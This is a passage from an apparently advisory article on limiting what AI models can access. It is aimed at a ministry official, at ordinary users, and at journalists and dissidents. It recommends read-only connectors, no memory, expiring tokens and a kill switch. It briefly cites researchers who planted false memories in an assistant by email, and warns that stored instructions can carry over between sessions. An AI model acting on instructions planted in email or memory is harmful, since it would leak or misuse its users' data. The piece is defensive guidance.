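She could reasonably connect her own calendar and a separate mailbox for agendas, travel and invitations. Handling these is close to the low-risk tasks the security agencies have in mind. The separate mailbox matters because Google, for example, offers no permission limited to one folder, so connecting her main mailbox would give the assistant far more access than it needs. ETSI's rule on permissions is meant to prevent this.

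She should store her negotiating limits, advice to her minister and personnel matters where the assistant can't open them, and she shouldn't type them into it either. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends training staff to keep sensitive information out of their prompts. This is easy to forget because connectors get most of the attention, but a typed question can reveal just as much. She should also keep her private email and encrypted chats disconnected from the assistant.

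The ministry should then demand these settings:

- **Read-only access, with no live web browsing.** David C's rule would deny the assistant powerful tools while it reads the delegation's email. If she does need it to send messages, she should approve each one herself, as the joint advice recommends for actions that are hard to reverse.
- **No memory, or a separate one for each negotiation.** This guards against the false memories that Torres and colleagues planted by email. The Isle of Man centre also warns that stored instructions can affect later sessions.
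- **Tokens that expire at the end of the day.** The joint advice would have them expire even sooner, when each job is finished.
- **Deletion of chats after 30 days or less.** None of the agencies sets a limit, but shorter retention leaves less to demand or steal.
- **Logs that the ministry holds.** ETSI requires the logging, but the ministry has to decide who can read them.
- **A way to cut the assistant off at once.** The NCSC asked for this in August. It should include revoking the tokens at the mail service, since closing the chat window doesn't do that.

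These settings would make an assistant much less pleasant to use. The official would have to look up anything sensitive in her files herself. That seems worth it for someone whose notes a foreign government would pay to read, but the ministry should expect some staff to break the rules by using a personal ChatGPT account. Offering them a decent approved assistant is probably the best way to prevent that.

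### Ordinary users

Most people need far fewer precautions. Someone who isn't of interest to a foreign government gains little from choosing a provider by jurisdiction or avoiding connectors altogether. They are more likely to lose data to a criminal who steals tokens from a company, as happened to Drift's customers, or to a browser extension that copies their chats.

The most useful precautions for individual users are a strong password and two-factor authentication on the chatbot account, because that account may also give access to their email. They should also disconnect services they no longer use, leave on the setting that requires their approval before the assistant sends email, and install few browser extensions. NIST hasn't yet addressed agents for individuals, so people shouldn't expect an official label on a consumer assistant to mean much.

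### Journalists and dissidents

A ministry is usually safest with a provider under its own country's law, but a journalist or dissident may need a foreign one, because their own government may be the one trying to read their chats. Someone in exile from China should avoid Chinese providers and might be well served by an American one. An American reporter with sources in the US government has more reason to worry about a US warrant than the exile does.

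Whichever provider they choose, they should never connect an assistant to anything that identifies a source. They should leave on Signal's setting that blocks assistants from capturing its screens, and keep Signal off any computer running an agent such as OpenClaw. Deleting a chat afterwards isn't enough, because a court can order the provider to keep it.

A small model that runs offline can summarise a public report or translate a document without sending it to anyone. For an interview with a source, a journalist would want to run the model on a separate, encrypted laptop that doesn't travel, because police or border guards may seize a laptop the journalist travels with. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a sensible choice for less sensitive work. Dissidents have particular reason to take these precautions, because states already use AI to watch them. Official guidance is of limited use to them,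 because agencies wrote it for organisations with a security team.
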